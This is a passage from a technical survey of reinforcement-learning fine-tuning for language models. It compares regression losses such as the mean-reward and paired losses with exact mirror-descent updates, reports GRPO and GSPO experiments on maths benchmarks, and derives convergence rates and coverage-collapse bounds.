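- with paired responses, the loss is 2V(π).

Huang and colleagues prove the results for the mean-reward and paired losses, and the same argument gives the result for the exact b. V is zero only for the exact update, so the paired loss and the loss with the exact b have the correct minimiser. The mean-reward loss has an extra term that favours policies near π_k, so minimising it gives a different policy.

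Xu and colleagues describe another method, from Bartoldson and colleagues, that replaces b with the group average of the remaining terms, r − (1/η) log(π/π_k), and holds this average fixed when differentiating. When the averages are exact, the method's gradient equals that of V, so the method is another form of the paired loss.

The first step on any of these losses is, in expectation, an ordinary policy-gradient step, so their expected update directions can differ only after the policy has moved. At π = π_k the log-ratio is zero, so the gradient is −(2/η) E_(π_k)[(r − b)∇ log π] = −(2/η)∇J, where J is the expected reward. Replacing b with anything that doesn't depend on y leaves this gradient unchanged, and the paired loss doubles it.

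### A case with 10% success

Suppose a correct answer earns reward 1, a wrong answer earns 0, π_k is correct 10% of the time, and η = 2. The normaliser is Z_k = 0.9 + 0.1e² ≈ 1.639, so the exact log-normaliser ηb is about 0.494. Replacing b with the mean reward r̄ gives ηr̄ = 0.2. Averaging the regression identity under π_k shows that the difference, about 0.294, equals KL(π_k‖π̂).

The exact update multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 4.51 and that of each wrong answer by 0.61, which raises the success rate from 10% to 45.1%. The mean-reward loss has target log-ratios of 1.8 and −0.2, or factors of 6.05 and 0.82. Those factors would make the probabilities sum to 1.34, so no policy can match both targets. The best-fitting policy has factors of 3.45 and 0.73, which give a success rate of 34.5%.

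The paired loss has the right minimiser but gets its information from only 18% of its pairs, those with one correct and one wrong answer. The log-ratios should differ by 2 in these pairs and be equal in all the others. The loss does not specify the level of the log-ratios, which follows from the requirement that the probabilities sum to one.

### The χ² penalty in the mean-reward loss

Xu and colleagues worked out what the mean-reward loss optimises. Write u(y) = log(π(y)/π_k(y)). For one prompt, the program minimises ½ E_(π_k)[(u − ηA)²] subject to E_(π_k)[exp(u)] = 1. With a multiplier c for the constraint, setting the derivative to zero gives

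u(y) + c exp(u(y)) = η A(y)

In the exact update, u equals ηA minus the same constant for every response. Here u = ηA − c exp(u), so the amount subtracted is largest for the responses whose probability rises most. Xu and colleagues solve this equation using the Lambert W function, the inverse of w exp(w), and obtain u = ηA − W(c exp(ηA)).

The same condition is the optimality condition of another penalised problem:

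maximise E_π[r] − (1/η) KL(π‖π_k) − (c/2η) χ²(π‖π_k), with χ²(π‖π_k) = E_(π_k)[(π/π_k − 1)²]

Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) equal to a constant gives r − (1/η)(u + 1) − (c/η)(exp(u) − 1) = constant, which is the previous equation except for terms that are the same for all responses. The substitute therefore produces an exact mirror-descent step for a mixed penalty. The χ² divergence squares the probability ratios, so it penalises large increases much more heavily than KL does.

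Averaging the condition under π_k gives c = KL(π_k‖π_(k+1)), so the developer does not choose c. This holds because the advantages average to zero and exp(u) averages to one. In the case with 10% success, c is about 0.162, so the χ² penalty has a weight of 0.041, compared with 0.5 for the KL penalty.

With larger η, the χ² penalty becomes the main restraint. For rewards of 0 and 1 and success rate p, its weight approaches p(1 − p)/2 as η grows, while the weight of the KL penalty goes to zero. The table gives the success rates after one step with each minimiser:

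| Success rate before | Exact, η = 2 | Mean reward, η = 2 | Exact, η = 10 | Mean reward, η = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.9% | 6.0% | 99.6% | 26.0% |
| 10% | 45.1% | 34.5% | 99.96% | 74.6% |
| 50% | 88.1% | 83.3% | 99.995% | 99.7% |

At η = 10, one exact step raises the success rate to nearly 100% on every prompt, including those where the policy succeeds 1% of the time. The mean-reward step is almost as large for a prompt with 50% success, but much smaller when success is rare. For large η, the exact step multiplies a wrong answer's probability by about exp(−η)/p, where p is the success rate before the step, and the mean-reward step multiplies it by about exp(−ηp).

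This caution slows learning on the hardest prompts, but b is also hardest to estimate on those prompts. Suppose η = 20, the success rate is 10%, and the program estimates b for one response from 15 others. With probability 0.21, none of the 15 is correct. The estimated log-normaliser is then 0, when its true value is 17.7. The mean reward multiplied by η would also be estimated as 0, but its true value is 2, so the error is about a ninth as large.

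Xu and colleagues simulated both targets at η = 20 with success rates from 1% to 20%, and found much larger errors for the sampled normaliser when success was rare and responses were few. Their analysis puts the threshold at roughly 1/p responses, where p is the success rate, or 100 responses when p is 1%. They suggest adjusting η to each prompt's success rate, but leave this for future work.

Dividing each response's squared error by its length, as Xu and colleagues do in their experiments, does not change the minimiser if every error can be zero. With the mean reward, the errors generally cannot all be zero, so this weighting makes the fit closer for short responses than for long ones.

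### Experiments against GRPO

Developers often reuse responses from an older version of the model because generating new ones takes a lot of compute, as Xu and colleagues explain in a summary for the ICML conference. They tested the mean-reward loss under these conditions by training Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on DAPO-Math-17k, a set of mathematics problems, with rewards of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. In each round, the current policy wrote 16 responses to each of 512 prompts. They then took 16 gradient steps, each on the responses to 32 prompts, so the later steps used responses from a slightly outdated policy.

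GRPO used a clipping limit of 0.2 and no penalty to a reference policy. Xu and colleagues also tested GSPO, a relative of GRPO that clips a length-adjusted ratio for the whole response, and an ordinary policy gradient that generated new responses for every step. The scores are average accuracies in per cent on two years of AIME, a mathematics competition, with 32 attempts at each problem:

| Model | Method | 1/η | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
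|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | – | 17.08 | 10.52 | 13.80 |
| | GSPO | – | 15.52 | 11.98 | 13.75 |
| | Policy gradient, new responses | – | 18.65 | 18.33 | 18.49 |
| | Mean-reward loss | 0.005 | 19.69 | 19.48 | 19.58 |
| | Mean-reward loss | 0.01 | 17.60 | 17.50 | 17.55 |
| | Mean-reward loss | 0.02 | 22.50 | 16.67 | 19.58 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | GRPO | – | 36.56 | 27.92 | 32.24 |
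| | GSPO | – | 53.33 | 34.58 | 43.96 |
| | Mean-reward loss | 0.01 | 50.00 | 35.10 | 42.55 |
| | Mean-reward loss | 0.1 | 50.83 | 37.19 | 44.01 |

The mean-reward loss clearly outperformed GRPO on both models but only matched GSPO on the larger one. On the smaller model, some of its results were above the ordinary policy gradient's and some below, but they differ by no more than one might expect from the choice of η, so the squared loss itself gives no clear gain in accuracy. Training was faster, however, taking 0.0126 milliseconds per token compared with 0.0569 for the policy gradient with new responses, because generating large batches is much more efficient.

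The χ² penalty's contribution is less certain. Apart from a constant factor and the division by length, each response's gradient in these runs is (A − u/η)∇ log π, where u is the log-ratio. The smaller model used 1/η = 0.005, so a change of 10 in a response's log-probability adjusts its advantage by only 0.05, while the rewards of correct and wrong answers differ by 2. The smaller model's runs were therefore probably close to a policy gradient on slightly old responses, without importance ratios or clipping. The larger model is a better test of the regression because it used 1/η = 0.1, at which the same change adjusts the advantage by 1.

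Xu and colleagues also trained the smaller model with the sampled normaliser. Training was highly unstable and could collapse, even with a much larger 1/η. They attribute this to errors in the estimated target, and the formula for the first gradient step helps to explain how such errors do damage. Suppose that 4 of 16 responses are correct and 1/η = 0.01. If the program estimates the baseline for each response from the other 15, the two methods multiply the gradients of the log-probabilities by these amounts:

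| Response | Mean reward | Sampled normaliser |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.60 | 0.02 |
| Wrong | −0.53 | −1.99 |

The sampled normaliser is close to the highest reward in the group, so nearly the whole update lowers the probability of wrong answers. Using it as the baseline gives the same expected gradient as using the mean reward, because neither baseline depends on the response it applies to, but the gradient estimate from a single batch is much noisier.

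The measured log-ratios changed in the direction expected from the mixed penalty. The largest falls in log-probability were smaller with the mean reward than with the sampled normaliser, and these falls grew as accuracy improved. This agreement does not establish that the penalty caused the higher scores.

### When the paired loss gives a natural gradient step

For a softmax linear policy with features φ, we can compare the paired loss with the natural gradient directly. Write the new parameters as θ_k + ηw. Then

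(1/η) log(π(y)/π_k(y)) = w · φ(y) − (1/η) log E_(π_k)[exp(η w · φ)]

The last term is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels:

L_pair = E_(π_k)[(w · (φ(y) − φ(y′)) − (r(y) − r(y′)))²] = 2 E_(π_k)[(w · (φ − φ̄) − A)²]

where φ̄ is the average of φ under π_k for the prompt. Since φ − φ̄ is the score, this is twice the least-squares problem whose solutions satisfy the natural gradient equation Fw = ∇J. Every exact minimiser of the paired loss therefore takes one NPG step of size η, and η need not be small.

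Huang and colleagues assume that the reward is also linear in the features, so r(x, y) = θ* · φ(x, y) for some vector θ*. Then w = θ* makes the loss zero, and the step θ_(k+1) = θ_k + ηθ* is both an NPG step and the exact mirror-descent step. Without this assumption, minimising the paired loss still gives an NPG step, but with fitted advantages instead of the true ones.

The result holds only for the paired loss. With the mean reward, the term D(π)²/η² shortens the step. When each response has its own free logit, the mean-reward minimiser at η = 0.5 gives probabilities within about 0.001 of the exact step's. At η = 4 the minimiser is (0.192, 0.431, 0.377), while the exact step gives (0.072, 0.268, 0.660).

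The result also assumes that the responses are sampled from π_k. If an older policy generated them, the regression weights them by that policy's probabilities, and the matrix in the equation is no longer the Fisher matrix at π_k. This makes no difference if the features can express the rewards and the responses cover every feature direction that affects the policy, because w = θ* still makes every error zero.

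Taking only a few gradient steps stops short of the minimiser, as in PPO with a KL penalty. A finite batch adds further error because training then minimises the average loss over only the sampled pairs.

In a neural network, an NPG step matches mirror descent to first order at best. If the network can represent the exact mirror-descent update, that update is still the minimiser of the paired loss at every η. So when the two methods differ, solving the regression exactly gives the mirror-descent update.

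### Losses with a fixed reference in the log-ratio

Several well-known methods use nearly the same regression but put π_ref in the denominator instead of π_k. They start from the identity for the KL-regularised optimum, r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. For numerical rewards, the paired version is

E_(π_k)[(β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − β log(π(y′)/π_ref(y′)) − (r(y) − r(y′)))²]

Huang and colleagues use this as the squared-loss form of online DPO, which draws new pairs from the current policy but keeps π_ref in the log-ratio. The original DPO applies a logistic loss to a fixed set of human choices and needs no numerical rewards. A*-PO, from *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, also keeps π_ref in the denominator.

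With a fixed reference in the denominator, the target is the same in every round of training, whereas REBEL with π_k in the denominator has a new target each round. Drawing new responses from π_k is therefore not enough to make a method mirror descent. To update the denominator and still penalise divergence from π_ref, a developer can replace r with the adjusted reward r − β log(π_k/π_ref). The exact minimiser of the paired loss is then the linearised mirror-descent update.

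An early use of this kind of regression in RLHF also kept the initial policy in the log-ratio. Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, fitted single tokens with the loss

E_(π_k)[(log π(a|s) − log π_ref(a|s) − A_k(s, a)/β)²]

Their method, APA, takes the normaliser to be 1. They argue that the advantages average to roughly zero under π_ref, so to first order their exponentials average to 1. The mean-reward loss relies on the same approximation, with advantages that average to exactly zero under π_k. Zhu and colleagues also prove that the exact minimiser of the APA loss is the normalised target policy. But the loss omits the normaliser, so the proof is valid only where the normaliser is 1. Elsewhere no policy can match all the targets, and the fit is a compromise between them, as in the case with 10% success.

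In the main experiments, Zhu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 125 million, 1 billion and 6 billion parameters on a dataset of helpful and harmless responses, with three random seeds each. APA reached a higher reward than PPO at every size for the same number of samples. Its divergence from the initial policy was similar or lower, except on the largest model, where PPO's was slightly lower. The same reward model provided the training signal and the final scores, so the comparison cannot detect reward hacking. Without its KL penalty, PPO learned as fast as APA but moved further from the initial policy for the same reward.

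Zhu and colleagues also tested advantage-weighted regression, which raises the log-probability of each sampled token with weight exp(A_k/β). If the model can represent it, the exact solution is the multiplicative-weights update of π_k with η = 1/β, so there is no need to estimate b. But the weights grow exponentially with the advantage, and at β = 0.1 the loss exploded. They had to raise β to 1, whereas APA, in which the advantage enters linearly, trained at 0.1.

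## Working out which convergence guarantee applies

The rates below assume exact rewards and gradients, so they leave out sampling noise. Under that assumption, the number of updates needed to converge depends on whether the objective has a KL penalty to π_ref, whether the policy makes one choice or a sequence of them, whether each update follows the natural or the ordinary gradient, and whether every response has its own logit. Theorems exist for most of these combinations, and using one that doesn't fit can misjudge the number of updates by a factor of thousands.

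### A KL penalty on whole responses

The linearised update, π_(k+1) ∝ π_k^(1−ηβ) · π*^(ηβ), has the simplest guarantee. Each step multiplies log π_k − log π* by 1 − ηβ, up to a constant shared by all responses. To remove the constant, let S_k be the largest value of log(π_k/π*) minus its smallest value. Then S_k = |1 − ηβ|^k · S_0, so the policy converges whenever ηβ is between 0 and 2. With ηβ = 0.25, the factor is 0.75 and S_k shrinks a hundredfold in about 16 steps. The exact-penalty update has the factor 1/(1 + ηβ) = 0.8 and needs about 21 steps, but it converges for every positive η.

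The objective converges twice as fast as the log-probabilities. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random variables, gives KL(π_k‖π*) ≤ S_k²/8, and the value-gap identity multiplies this by β. If training starts from π_ref, then log(π_ref/π*) = log Z − r/β, so S_0 = R/β, where R is the highest reward minus the lowest. Therefore

J_β(π*) − J_β(π_k) ≤ (R²/8β)(1 − ηβ)^(2k)

In the three-response example with β = η = 0.5, this bound is 0.025 after four steps, and the true gap is 0.015. Eight steps reduce the bound a hundredfold.

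The number of responses and the rarity of the best one do not appear in the bound, because the ratio of π* to π_ref for any response lies between exp(−R/β) and exp(R/β). The bound is less useful when β is tiny. With η = 1 and β = 0.001, a hundredfold reduction in S_k takes about 4,600 steps, and the guarantees for unpenalised reward better describe the early part of the run.

### A KL penalty on sequences of tokens

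When the policy chooses one token at a time, the action values Q_k change as the policy for later tokens improves. Cen and colleagues prove linear convergence, meaning that an error bound shrinks by a constant factor at each step, for discounted problems with a logit for every state and action. The result also covers a KL penalty of weight β, by the earlier conversion from an entropy bonus. Let w = ηβ/(1 − γ), so that the current policy has the exponent 1 − w in their update. The theorem requires 0 < w ≤ 1, or equivalently 0 < η ≤ (1 − γ)/β for β > 0. The bound on the error in the action values is then multiplied by 1 − (1 − γ)w at each step. For a single choice the factor would be 1 − w. With later choices, it increases by wγ because the action values, which have weight w in the update, inherit the errors in later values, reduced only by the discount γ.

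This makes the guarantee much weaker for long sequences. With γ = 0.99, a hundredfold reduction takes about 1,840 steps at w = 0.25 and about 460 at w = 1, the largest permitted value. In *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods*, Liu and colleagues show that the objective needs half as many steps, because the objective gap is again quadratic in the log-ratios.

Cen and Chi also give Lan's bound, where the factor is the larger of γ and 1 − w, which is 0.99 in both cases here. The bound's constant contains the largest ratio of a state's starting probability to its long-run frequency under the optimal policy. In text generation, a finished response never returns to its prompt, so the prompt's long-run frequency is zero and the bound is infinite.

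Convergence is faster close to the optimum. At w = 1, Cen and colleagues prove that the error eventually shrinks quadratically, which roughly doubles the number of correct digits at each step. In Liu and colleagues' version, the gap after each step is at most γ²/(2β(1 − γ)) times the square of the gap before it. With γ = 0.99 and β = 0.5, that multiplier is 98, so the fast phase begins once the gap is below about 0.01. For smaller w, they prove that the gap in the objective eventually shrinks by a factor close to (1 − w)² per step, and that this factor is tight.

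This is the same factor as for a single choice because, by the value-gap identity, the shortfall in later values is quadratic in the log-ratios of the later choices. Once those log-ratios are small, Q_k is almost correct, and each state behaves like a separate problem.

Without a discount, γ = 1, so 1 − (1 − γ)w equals 1 and the theorem gives no convergence guarantee. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* points out that language models are trained without a discount, so much of the existing theory does not apply. It proves new guarantees for tabular natural gradients without a penalty.

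For responses of limited length, we can also argue backwards from the last token. Nothing follows it, so its log-ratio is multiplied by exactly 1 − ηβ at each step. The error it causes in the previous token's action values is multiplied by (1 − ηβ)² at each step, which shrinks it fast enough for the previous token to converge at the rate 1 − ηβ too, after a delay. By induction, every position eventually converges at this rate if 0 < ηβ < 1, but the delay can grow with the length of the response.

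### No penalty to the reference policy

When the objective is expected reward J alone, the rate depends on the probability p_0 that the starting policy π_0 gives an optimal response. Let π^opt be π_0 restricted to the optimal responses and rescaled to sum to one. Then KL(π^opt‖π_0) = log(1/p_0).

After t multiplicative-weights steps the policy is π_t ∝ π_0 exp(tηr), which maximises E_p[r] − (1/ηt) KL(p‖π_0) over all distributions p. Since π^opt is one of the candidates,

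J(π_t) − (1/ηt) KL(π_t‖π_0) ≥ J* − (1/ηt) KL(π^opt‖π_0)

where J* is the highest possible expected reward. The KL divergence on the left is never negative, so dropping it gives

J* − J(π_t) ≤ KL(π^opt‖π_0)/(ηt) = log(1/p_0)/(ηt)

With many prompts, the bound contains the average of log(1/p_0(x)) over prompts. Huang and colleagues measure the quality of a base model by its response coverage C, the average of 1/p_0(x) over prompts, where smaller values are better. The average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, so the gap is at most log(C)/(ηt).

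When updates are exact, the logarithm keeps the number of steps manageable even if successes are rare. At η = 0.5, the bound guarantees a gap below 0.1 after 47 steps if p_0 = 0.1, and after 277 steps if p_0 is one in a million. The bound also has no upper limit on η, because one exact step with a huge η reaches the optimum, so the number of steps is meaningful only if something else limits their size.

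For discounted problems, Agarwal and colleagues prove that the value V of the policy after T natural gradient steps from a uniform start satisfies

V* − V_T ≤ log|A|/(ηT) + 1/((1 − γ)²T)

where |A| is the number of actions, rewards are between 0 and 1, and each step multiplies probabilities by exp(ηA_k/(1 − γ)). Their proof writes the shortfall at step k as an average over the states that an optimal policy visits:

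V* − V_k = (1/η) E[KL(π*‖π_k) − KL(π*‖π_(k+1)) + log Z_k]

Here π* is an optimal policy for the unpenalised reward. When we add this up over all steps, all the KL terms cancel except the first and last, which gives the log|A| term. The sum of the log Z_k terms is at most the total improvement in value, up to a factor, which gives the (1 − γ)² term.

The bound does not depend on the number of states. If η is at least (1 − γ)² log|A|, the bound is at most 2/((1 − γ)²T). With γ = 0.99, the gap is therefore at most 1, or 1% of the largest possible value, after 20,000 steps. A language model does not start from a uniform policy, but the same proof works with the average of KL(π*‖π_0) in place of log|A|.

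### Why a 1/t bound and a linear rate can both hold

For a fixed problem, exact natural gradient steps eventually converge much faster than 1/t. In the three-response example with η = 0.5, the bound is 0.230 after 20 steps and 0.115 after 40, while the true gaps are 0.010 and 0.00007. By then the worst response has almost zero probability. The second-best response has a reward 0.5 lower than the best, so each step multiplies the ratio of its probability to the best response's by exp(−0.25), or about 0.78, and the gap shrinks at almost the same rate.

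The 1/t bound has to cover every problem at once, including those with nearly equal rewards. Suppose there are two responses with rewards 1 and 1 − Δ, and the policy starts at 50% for each. After t steps the gap is Δ/(1 + exp(ηΔt)). With η = 1:

| Difference in reward Δ | Gap at t = 10 | Gap at t = 100 | Gap at t = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.027 | 0.0000045 | below 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| 0.01 | 0.0048 | 0.0027 | 0.00000045 |
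| 0.001 | 0.00050 | 0.00048 | 0.00027 |
| Bound, log(2)/t | 0.069 | 0.0069 | 0.00069 |

The gap in every row eventually falls exponentially, but a different problem has the largest gap in each column, and that largest gap falls by a factor of ten when t grows tenfold. The largest gap over all Δ is about 0.28/(ηt), within a factor of 2.5 of the upper bound, so no general bound can improve on 1/t by more than a constant factor. Cen and Chi make the same argument for discounted problems, using a lower bound by Khodadadian and others, Δ/((1 − γ)|A|) · exp(−ηΔT), where Δ is the smallest advantage gap between an optimal and a non-optimal action. This bound is largest at Δ = 1/(ηT), where it is proportional to 1/T.

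Liu and colleagues show that, in a discounted problem, the gap to the optimum eventually shrinks by a factor close to exp(−ηΔ) per step, with nearly matching upper and lower bounds. They also prove linear convergence from the first step for any constant η, but the guaranteed factor depends on the probability of the best action during the run. With one correct and one wrong response, each step multiplies the gap by exactly 1/(1 + p_t(e^η − 1)), where p_t is the current success rate.

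A linear rate can therefore be a poor guide to the early part of training. With η = 1 and an initial success rate of one in a million, reaching a 99% success rate takes 19 steps, because each step multiplies the odds of success by e. The 1/t bound guarantees this within about 1,400 steps. A single linear rate guarantees it only within about 2.7 million, because it must apply the slowest factor of the run, the one at the start, to every step.

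### The ordinary softmax gradient

An ordinary gradient step changes each logit by the learning rate times the response's probability times its advantage. For the best response y*, the advantage is J* − J(π), so the gradient's component for y* is π(y*) · (J* − J(π)). The gradient can therefore be tiny either because the policy is nearly optimal or because it almost never gives the best response.

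Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, turned this observation into a rate. They assume one best response, rewards between 0 and 1, and a learning rate of 2/5, for which each step raises J by at least a fifth of the squared gradient norm. Let c be the smallest probability of the best response at any point in the run. Writing δ_t for the gap J* − J(π_t), we get

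δ_(t+1) ≤ δ_t − (c²/5) δ_t²

so 1/δ_t grows by at least c²/5 per step, and δ_t ≤ 5/(c²t). From a uniform policy over K responses, Mei and colleagues prove that the best response never becomes less likely than at the start, which gives 5K²/t.

The table compares the two gradients on one correct response with reward 1 and one wrong response with reward 0, using η = α = 0.4:

| Change in success rate | Natural gradient steps | Ordinary gradient steps |
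|---|---|---|
| From one in a million to 50% | 35 | about 1,250,000 |
| From 50% to 99% | 12 | about 135 |

In the first row, the ordinary step is slow because the policy rarely gives the correct response. In the second row, the policy is becoming deterministic, and each step moves the logits less than the one before. The gap is eventually close to 1/(2αt). Liu and colleagues prove that, with a constant learning rate, the gap eventually stays above some constant divided by t. They recover linear convergence by increasing the learning rate as the gradient shrinks. Adam also partly compensates for shrinking gradients, but their theorem does not cover it.

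With three or more responses, the probability of the best one can fall even while expected reward rises. For example, with Mei and colleagues' rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 and a policy of (0.01, 0.90, 0.09), the best response has the largest advantage, 0.171, but its logit rises by only 0.0017α. The second response has an advantage of 0.071, and its logit rises by 0.064α. The best response therefore loses about 5% of its probability per unit of α. Huang and colleagues build a one-prompt problem in which this effect makes convergence exponentially slow, even when training starts from a good base model and includes a KL penalty for moving away from it.

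When the objective is reward alone, an exact natural gradient step on whole responses never makes a highest-reward response less likely, because it multiplies each response's probability by exp(ηr) and then normalises. The natural gradient bound can therefore use p_0, the success rate at the start, whereas the bound from Mei and colleagues has to use the lowest success rate over the whole run.

Long sequences of decisions make the ordinary gradient's worst case more extreme. In 2021 Gen Li and others constructed discounted problems on which it takes an enormous number of steps just to bring the largest gap at any state down to 0.15. As Cen and Chi report, the number of steps is at least

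(c_1/α) · |S|^(2^(c_2/(1−γ)))

where |S| is the number of states and c_1 and c_2 are constants. The exponent itself grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), the effective length of the sequence. This is a statement about specially built problems, and the constants are unspecified, so it does not predict the length of any particular run. It does rule out a general guarantee that is polynomial in these quantities, even when the gradient is exact.

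Mei and colleagues prove that adding an entropy bonus gives the ordinary gradient a linear convergence rate. However, the exponent in Liu and colleagues' version contains the square of the smallest action probability during the run. If the smallest probability is one in a million, its square is 10⁻¹². Their theorem also limits the learning rate, and in their simulation of a random problem, the method did not converge with a large constant learning rate. The natural gradient's linear convergence rate does not depend on the smallest probability.

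### Features that cannot express the advantages

If responses share parameters, more steps may stop helping before the policy is optimal. For example, under the earlier restriction that the second and third logits must rise together, natural gradient steps from π_ref = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) keep the ratio between those two responses at 3 to 1. The policy therefore approaches (0, 0.75, 0.25). Its expected reward approaches 0.625, so the gap to the optimum never falls below 0.375.

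To see where this floor comes from, we can repeat the argument with cancelling KL terms, using fitted advantages Â_k in place of the true A_k. If each fit averages to zero under π_k and its values differ by at most G, the average gap over T steps is at most

log(1/p_0)/(ηT) + ηG²/8 + the average over steps of E_(π^opt)[A_k − Â_k]

The first two terms become small with many small steps, but the last does not. The last term measures how much the fit underestimates the advantage of optimal responses. In the restricted example, this error is 0.375 at every step, which exactly equals the final gap. The mean squared error under π_ref is still only 0.019, because the best response makes up just a tenth of the data.

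Agarwal and colleagues prove a related result for softmax linear policies and sequences of decisions. Their variant fits action values instead of advantages. With exact computation and a uniform start, the best of the first T policies falls short of any chosen comparison policy by at most

(BW/(1 − γ)) √(2 log|A|/T) + √(4|A| ε_bias)/(1 − γ)

B bounds the length of the feature vectors, and W bounds the length of the fitted weights. ε_bias is the transfer error, measured here on states that the comparison policy visits, with actions drawn uniformly. The part of the bound that shrinks now falls as 1/√T instead of 1/T, and the guarantee covers the best policy found so far, which may not be the last one.

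Another version of the guarantee uses the error on the training distribution, multiplied by the largest ratio of a state-action pair's frequency in the comparison data to its frequency in the starting data. If the starting data contain an important choice a thousand times less often than the comparison data do, the worst-case bound on the squared error is a thousand times larger. Better features and better data coverage can therefore both lower the error floor.

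For a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the factor |A| is so large that, even with γ = 0, a floor below 0.1 requires ε_bias to be below 5 × 10⁻⁸. The bound for whole responses above avoids this factor because it depends directly on the error on optimal responses, but computing that error requires knowing which responses are optimal.

With a KL penalty, errors stop accumulating because each step discounts earlier errors. Suppose the fitted adjusted reward is wrong by at most ε for every response and 0 < ηβ ≤ 1. The spread S_k then settles at or below 2ε/β, and the gap in J_β settles at or below ε²/(2β). With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.5, the bound on the gap is 0.01. Cen and colleagues prove a corresponding result for sequences, with a floor proportional to the largest error in the action values. Requiring the largest error to be small is strict, because one badly misjudged response violates the requirement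 even if the policy never gives that response.

### What the theorems leave out for language models

None of these theorems applies directly to a working language model. The main obstacle differs from one result to the next:

| Guarantee | Main obstacle in a language model |
|---|---|
| Linear rate for whole responses with a KL penalty | Shared weights cannot move each log-probability separately |
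| Linear rate for discounted decisions with a penalty | Training uses no discount, and prefixes share weights |
| log(1/p_0)/(ηt) without a penalty | The exact step needs a free logit for every response |
| 5/(c²t) for the ordinary gradient | It needs free logits, and c is unknown and may be tiny |
| Error floor for softmax linear policies | The features change during training, and the vocabulary is large |

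Huang and colleagues object that most earlier guarantees either assume a uniform starting policy or cannot rule out poor results from a good base model. The criticism is fair for the ordinary-gradient bounds and for the natural-gradient theorem as Agarwal and colleagues state it. The bound with log(1/p_0) accounts for the base model, but it applies only to updates that nobody can carry out exactly. Huang and colleagues' own guarantees for softmax linear policies are closer to practice because they model fine-tuning on frozen pretrained features. They cover variants of PPO with and without clipping, as long as training resets the reference policy.

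The assumption of exact gradients also leaves out the number of samples needed to find good responses. In the comparison above, 35 natural gradient steps raised a success rate of one in a million to 50% because every step used the true advantage of a response that the policy almost never gives. A program that learns rewards only from its own samples would need about a million responses, on average, to see that response once.

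## Choosing between a fixed and a reset reference policy

Even with exact gradients, training can lose a good response that the base model gives often. Whether it does depends partly on the reference policy in the KL penalty. A developer can keep the starting model as the reference throughout, which fixes the optimal policy π* in advance, or reset the reference by replacing π_ref with the latest policy at intervals. Resets let the policy reach higher reward, but the starting model then no longer limits how far it moves.

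### Coverage collapse

Huang and colleagues illustrate the danger with one prompt and 102 possible responses. The best response has reward 1, the second-best has 0.8, and the other 100 have 0. The base model gives the best response with probability 1/16 and the second-best with probability 1/3, and splits the rest equally among the others. Training uses REINFORCE with exact gradients, a learning rate of 1 and a KL penalty to the base model with β ≈ 0.042. The first ten steps work out as follows:

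| Steps | Best response | Second-best | All others | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.062 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.053 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.037 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.60 |

The best response has the largest advantage but loses probability from the first step. The ordinary gradient changes the logits of common responses more, so the best response's logit rises by only 0.042, while the second-best's rises by 0.157. Each useless response is so rare that its logit falls by only 0.002. The useless responses therefore lose probability mainly because the second-best response's logit rises, which also takes probability from the best response.

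Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse. Response coverage, defined here as 1 divided by the best response's probability, worsens from 16 to 27 in ten steps. Once the policy almost always gives the second-best response, expected reward stays near 0.8 for a long time and first reaches 0.99 after 7,364 steps.

An exact mirror-descent step with η = 0.78 would instead raise the best response's probability from 0.063 to 0.100. The collapse therefore comes from taking ordinary gradient steps toward a distant target, and a fixed reference would not cause it if the updates were exact.

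### How strong the lower bound is

The formal result uses a similar problem that depends on the accuracy ε the developer wants, for any ε up to 1/64. The best response has reward 1 and the second-best 1 − 3ε, while about 1/ε further responses have reward 0. The base model gives these three groups probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, so its coverage is 6. Suppose that REINFORCE, with a learning rate α of at most 1/5, eventually stays within ε of the highest possible reward. Huang and colleagues prove that at some earlier step the coverage must lie between (1/7) exp(1/(4√ε)) and 3 exp(1/(4√ε)), and that expected reward rises all the way to that step. With a KL penalty to the base model, the total number of steps is at least

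exp(1/(4√ε)) / (630 α√ε)

Without a penalty it is at least (2/(315α)) exp(1/(16ε)), which grows much faster. With α = 0.2 the bounds are:

| Target gap ε | Worst coverage, at least | Steps with a penalty, at least | Steps without a penalty, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.7 | 1 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 388 | 681 | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| 0.0001 | 10¹⁰ | 6 × 10¹⁰ | about 10²⁷⁰ |

The penalty cannot prevent the collapse because it has to be weak. At the KL-regularised optimum, the best response is ½ exp(3ε/β) times as likely as the second-best. The optimum comes within ε of the highest reward only if this ratio is at least 2, so β can be at most 3ε/log 4. For ε = 0.0001, that is about 0.0002. If the best response becomes a million times less likely than under the base model, the penalty raises its adjusted reward by only 0.003, while its advantage is multiplied by a probability a million times smaller.

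Sampling from the base model would solve the same problem easily, since 26 responses include the best one with 99% probability. But the stalled policy loses little, because always giving the second-best response falls short of the maximum by only 3ε, which is 0.0003 for the very large figures in the last row. At a target gap of 0.01, the bounds are almost uninformative. The theorem proves that a good base model does not guarantee efficient training, but not that language models commonly stall this way. The 102-response run, with its gap of 0.2, is closer to a failure that a developer would care about, and its delay is thousands of steps rather than exponentially many.

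The theorem also measures success by reward alone. A developer who wants the policy to stay near the starting model can choose a β large enough that the proof no longer applies, and accept the lower reward of π*.

### Approximate policy mirror descent

The remedy that Huang and colleagues propose is to reset the reference every round. Their approximate policy mirror descent (APMD) starts from the base model and, in round k, aims at the multiplicative-weights update of the latest policy:

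π̂_k(y|x) ∝ π_k(y|x) exp(η r(x, y))

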